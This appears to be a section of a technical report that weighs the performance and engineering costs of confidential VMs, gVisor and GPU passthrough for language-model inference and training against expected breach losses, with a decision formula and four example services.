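A stronger boundary is worth having only if it costs less than the breaches it prevents. Part of that cost is for computing power, and the amount needed depends as much on the software inside the boundary as on the boundary itself. The best evidence for this comes from confidential VMs, which researchers have measured in the most detail.

### Confidential computing on eight B200 GPUs

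Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran every test on the same GPUs and disks, both in a TDX confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential mode and in an ordinary VM with both features off. They restarted the machine between runs because earlier work can leave a GPU in a state that slows it down. An early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

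Employees of Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, wrote the paper, so they have an interest in low overhead figures. Their baseline is an ordinary VM, not a container, so the results leave out the overhead of virtualization itself. They didn't measure start-up or attestation.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, SGLang with NVIDIA's patches | Under 1% of throughput |
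| One GPU, SGLang as released | 34–39% of throughput |
| Large model split over four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| The same model over eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Asad and Grunseid summarize their results as losses of 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for badly configured software and 10–13% for training. The training range excludes the 8-bit run. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training, so a company that now trains in 8 bits can expect either a larger loss or a change of method.

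The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication, including the commands the CPU sends to start each calculation. A command took 3.45 microseconds in the ordinary VM and 15.7 in the confidential one, an increase Asad and Grunseid attribute to the encrypted control channel. With all eight GPUs in one confidential group, a command took about 31 microseconds.

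Twelve microseconds per command add up because a model may need nearly 200 commands for each step, and each step produces one token per request. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a step as a CUDA graph, a sequence that the GPU replays on a single command. With the whole step recorded as one graph, the test program's step took 2.50 milliseconds in the ordinary VM and 2.59 in the confidential one.

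Real servers fall between these extremes. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another), so it sent about 185 commands per step. At 12.25 microseconds per command, the expected delay is 2.27 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28. With eight requests at a time, vLLM lost a third of its speed. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when the server handles more requests together. Asad and Grunseid project a loss of about 15% at the request volumes of a commercial service.

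SGLang's 34–39% loss comes instead from the GPU waiting between steps. An efficient server prepares the next step while the latest token is still being copied back from the GPU, but in confidential mode that copy blocks the program that does this preparation. The GPU was busy 74% of the time in the ordinary VM and 57% in the confidential one. NVIDIA's patches move the copy to a separate thread, which removes nearly all of the loss.

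No patch removes the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. GPUs that share a model combine their partial results after every layer. Encrypting this traffic on the B200s reduced bandwidth by 10–18% and made small messages about four times slower. The GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads a prompt, because they process all its tokens at once. Longer answers spread that delay over more tokens, so the performance loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to 1–4% for 2,048-token answers. Encryption slows training more than inference, because training exchanges large amounts of data at every step.

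Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. It also frees four GPUs, which are worth far more than the 1.5% lost to confidentiality.

### Do other measurements agree?

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested the newer B300 and the older H200. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference, so it has the same commercial interest as Confidential.ai. They also found a slowdown of about 1% with adapted software and about 30% with standard vLLM under heavy load. The slowdown was much larger under light load. With a single request on eight B300 GPUs, the time between tokens rose by 118%. Users would notice that, but the GPUs have spare capacity at such times, so the operator may not need more machines.

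Their training runs lost 18–32% of throughput, well above Asad and Grunseid's range. The largest losses were in LoRA, which adapts a model by training only a small set of added weights. Each LoRA step does less arithmetic but needs much the same commands and transfers, so the delays take up a larger share of its time. A company that mostly adapts existing models should plan to lose about 30% of throughput, not 10%.

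Throughput losses in confidential mode can be low, but this is far from automatic. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park, Thans and colleagues at Virginia Tech and MIT, 2026) measured losses of 1–13% with vLLM and 3–66% with SGLang. Verma and Drean found that SGLang lost less than vLLM, most likely because their version of SGLang included NVIDIA's patches. An operator therefore can't reliably predict the loss from the choice of inference server alone and has to test the exact version. Park and Thans also found that the percentage increase in the delay users experience was often twice the percentage drop in throughput, because slower requests wait in longer queues.

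### gVisor and GPU passthrough

gVisor should add little overhead to inference. Most GPU traffic bypasses the Sentry because it goes through shared memory (gVisor, 2023), and the developers now describe GPU performance as near-native. The Sentry's network code still adds overhead for an inference server that handles many small network requests.

Virtual machines with GPU passthrough also run inference at nearly full speed. OpenNebula, which develops virtualization software, compared vLLM in an ordinary virtual machine with passthrough (not a microVM) to vLLM running directly on the host. Throughput differed by at most 4%, and the slowest response times by at most 3%.

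Passthrough can cause a larger slowdown in training, where the CPU may have to prepare a lot of data for the GPU. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, measured an average slowdown of 13% over three training tasks and 37% in the worst case, an image task on eight GPUs. They used V100 GPUs, which are several generations old. They expect a larger slowdown on newer GPUs, which would finish sooner and spend more of their time waiting for data, but they did not test this.

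Loading weights differs because the data must first be read from disk, and under gVisor the Sentry handles those reads. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes gVisor in use for AI agents in healthcare, puts the overhead at 20–40% for sequential reads. The test servers in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) read their drive at 4.9 gigabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte model would load in about 29 seconds. The gVisor overhead would raise that to 34–40 seconds each time the server starts.

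Reads in a virtual machine also slow down somewhat because they go through a virtual disk, but passthrough keeps the copy from main memory to the GPU fast. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes per second in their ordinary VM, enough to copy the 140 gigabytes in under 3 seconds. In confidential mode they measured 3.5 gigabytes per second, which is slower than the drive and stretches the copy to 40 seconds.

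That last figure is close to a worst case. In another of their tests, the encrypted copy reached about 10 gigabytes per second. Programmers normally speed up copies by using pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch data directly. Verma and Drean found that pinned memory is slower than ordinary memory in confidential mode. Pinned copies fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while copies from ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15. At 15 gigabytes per second, the drive is the bottleneck again.

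The encrypted copy continues to slow a service that keeps moving models in and out of GPU memory. Park and Thans report that keeping part of a model in main memory raised the cost, measured by throughput, by more than 150%.

Small faults can also slow a sandbox more than its design does. luiscape, a gVisor contributor, reported in *nvproxy* that copying data back from the GPU ran at 5.1 gigabytes per second, against 10.8 in an ordinary container. The cause was a host setting for memory page size, and a one-line change restored the speed. Operators who see a large GPU slowdown under gVisor should check for this kind of fault before blaming the sandbox.

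### Costs that throughput figures leave out

Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory than ordinary containers. According to *kata containers feature parity analysis*, a report for the AI platform Backend.AI, Kata Containers adds 125 to 500 milliseconds to a cold start and 15 to 150 megabytes of memory per pod. Half a second would be a noticeable delay for an agent that runs a one-second command in a new sandbox, and a thousand sandboxes on one server would use 15 to 150 gigabytes of extra memory.

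Either adds relatively little to an inference server's start-up time, which is already long. The server has to load the weights, compile code, measure how much memory it can give the KV cache and record its CUDA graphs. *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start* (robcronin, 2026) found that storing the container image without compression made llama.cpp start 1.35 times as fast but vLLM only 1.02 times as fast, since vLLM spends most of its start-up on this kind of preparation.

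Snapshots can skip much of that preparation. Modal (2025), a cloud company that runs customers' code in gVisor, saves CPU and GPU memory after a program has started and restores it later, which made some starts up to ten times faster. Kata has no equivalent, according to the Backend.AI report. For a service that starts GPU programs on demand, that difference matters much more than half a second of boot time.

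Passthrough also gives each physical GPU to a single virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* rules out sharing through vGPU. Bitchebe and Balmau found their GPUs busy between 18% and 62% of the time during training, and no other VM can use the idle time. If four customers whose small models could share one GPU each get their own, the GPU bill quadruples, which is far more expensive than any slowdown measured so far.

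Each virtual machine adds a guest kernel to patch, besides the host's kernel and the VMM. Long patching delays in products that bundle a VMM suggest that this work is easy to neglect. gVisor has no guest kernel, but operators have to wait for it to support new NVIDIA drivers.

Setting up the machines also takes engineering time. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found B200 servers harder to virtualize than H100 servers. *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025) describes how they pieced the method together from NVIDIA's manuals, Linux forums and VMM documentation. Because they published their findings, the next company should need less time.

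Confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and restricts the GPU's timers, because precise timings could leak secrets. Engineers can still measure the CPU side and the total speed. Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data directly to or from GPU memory. Some large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, and they need those fast copies to pass the KV cache between the groups. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a service, so its performance loss in confidential mode could be well outside the range they reported.

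The hardware must also support confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Early Access* release of confidential containers worked only with AMD processors and H100 or H200 GPUs. NVIDIA's newer guide, *Deploy Confidential Containers*, covers AMD and Intel processors, but administrators still need access to the host's firmware and kernel settings. A company that rents virtual machines doesn't have that access, so it depends on what its provider offers. A company with older GPUs would have to replace them.

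### A rule for deciding

These costs can be set against the expected loss from breaches. Stronger isolation pays when

B × o + F < (p0 − p1) × L

Here B is the yearly computing bill, and o is the slowdown, expressed as the fractional increase in that bill for the same work. F is the yearly engineering cost, including patching and lost tools. The yearly chance of a breach is p0 with the present isolation and p1 with the stronger kind, and L is the loss from a breach. Dividing the left side by L gives the smallest drop in the yearly chance of a breach that would justify the change.

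In a hypothetical example, a company spends $20 million a year on computing and expects a 3% slowdown, $0.4 million in engineering costs and a $50 million loss if a breach occurs. The slowdown costs $0.6 million, which brings the total to $1 million, so the annual chance of a breach has to fall by at least 2 percentage points to justify the cost. If bad configuration raises the slowdown to 35%, the slowdown costs $7 million, the total is $7.4 million, and the chance has to fall by at least 14.8 points.

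Benchmarks usually report lost throughput, which is not quite the same as o. A service that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more machines, but one that loses 35% needs 54% more (1 divided by 0.65). In the invented example, using 54% raises the required drop to 22.3 points. If a service's machines are half idle, it may need no extra machines at either level of loss, and o is then zero.

p0 and p1 are the weak part of the rule because nobody publishes yearly breach rates for each isolation level, and counts of published flaws are a poor substitute. The chance of a breach can also jump on the day an exploit like Copy Fail's becomes public, then fall again once the operator has patched. Two competent engineers could estimate p0 for the same service at 0.5% and 10%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

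It is therefore safer to calculate the required drop and judge whether it is plausible. The drop can't be larger than p0, so at a 35% slowdown the company would have to believe that its annual chance of this kind of breach is at least 14.8%, or about one in seven. Few companies could defend that number, so they should fix the software before debating probabilities. At a 3% slowdown, one breach every fifty years is enough to justify the stronger isolation, provided it prevents nearly all such breaches.

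The difference between p0 and p1 covers only attacks that the stronger level would stop. A hijacked inference server exposes its users' prompts at every level, so that risk cancels out. In the rule, L is the decision-maker's own loss, so a cloud provider whose contracts limit its liability will value a breach at less than it costs its customers and will tend to buy too little isolation. But a company that could not survive the loss has reason to spend more than the rule's limit, as people do when they buy insurance. The same million dollars may also reduce risk more if the company spends it on faster patching or on keeping credentials off its servers.

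### Four services

A file-conversion worker opens files from strangers all day, so its p0 is high, but its computing bill is small. With invented figures of $100,000 for B, 40% for o, $100,000 for F and $20 million for L, the required drop is 0.7 percentage points. A Firecracker microVM with no network card, which the host discards after each file, suits this worker. Converting a large file takes far longer than starting the microVM. If the operator rents virtual machines that can't run others inside them, gVisor is the better choice, and its slower file reads matter little for this work. A worker that converts secret weights on someone else's hardware needs a confidential VM around the sandbox.

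On a private server that runs one company's own model for its own staff, an ordinary container is usually enough. gVisor's *Performance Guide* makes a similar point about a trusted database, which gains little from a sandbox because the users' data is already inside the database. The weights and prompts are likewise already inside the model server, so p1 is barely lower than p0, as long as the host holds no reusable credentials and does not enforce the traffic limits itself. The choice would change if the machine also ran a second customer's model, or if the server accepted images or videos from outsiders. For images and videos, moving only the decoder to a gVisor sandbox adds less overhead than moving the whole server.

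A GPU cloud that runs customers' own images has the highest p0 of the four, because any customer can run an exploit against NVIDIA's driver or wait for the next flaw like NVIDIAScape. A breach also reaches many customers at once. Each customer should have a separate virtual machine with GPU passthrough, run by QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor. This slows inference by only a few percent.

The case for giving each customer a whole GPU is much weaker if most customers need only part of one. Suppose the $20 million bill in the invented example assumes four customers per GPU. Giving each customer a whole GPU would add $60 million, which is more than the entire $50 million loss, so it would not be justified even if a breach were certain. Such a cloud could share GPUs only among customers it has vetted, or use vGPU and trust NVIDIA's software on the host. Modal's use of gVisor is a reasonable choice for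 short jobs that depend on fast starts, but it leaves the host's driver exposed, and the operator must patch that driver quickly.

Companies that send private prompts to a model on rented hardware need a confidential VM with GPUs in confidential mode if the provider might be the attacker. gVisor and ordinary microVMs do not reduce that risk, so money spent on them for that purpose is wasted.

The performance lost to a confidential VM depends on the traffic. With patched software and long answers, the loss is a few percent, but a service that reads long documents and returns one-line answers from a model split over several GPUs could lose 14% or more. If nobody checks the attestation, the confidential VM does not reduce the risk. Customers who fear a determined operator with physical access, which the TEE.fail attack requires, should run the model on hardware they own, where an ordinary VM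 or container may be enough.
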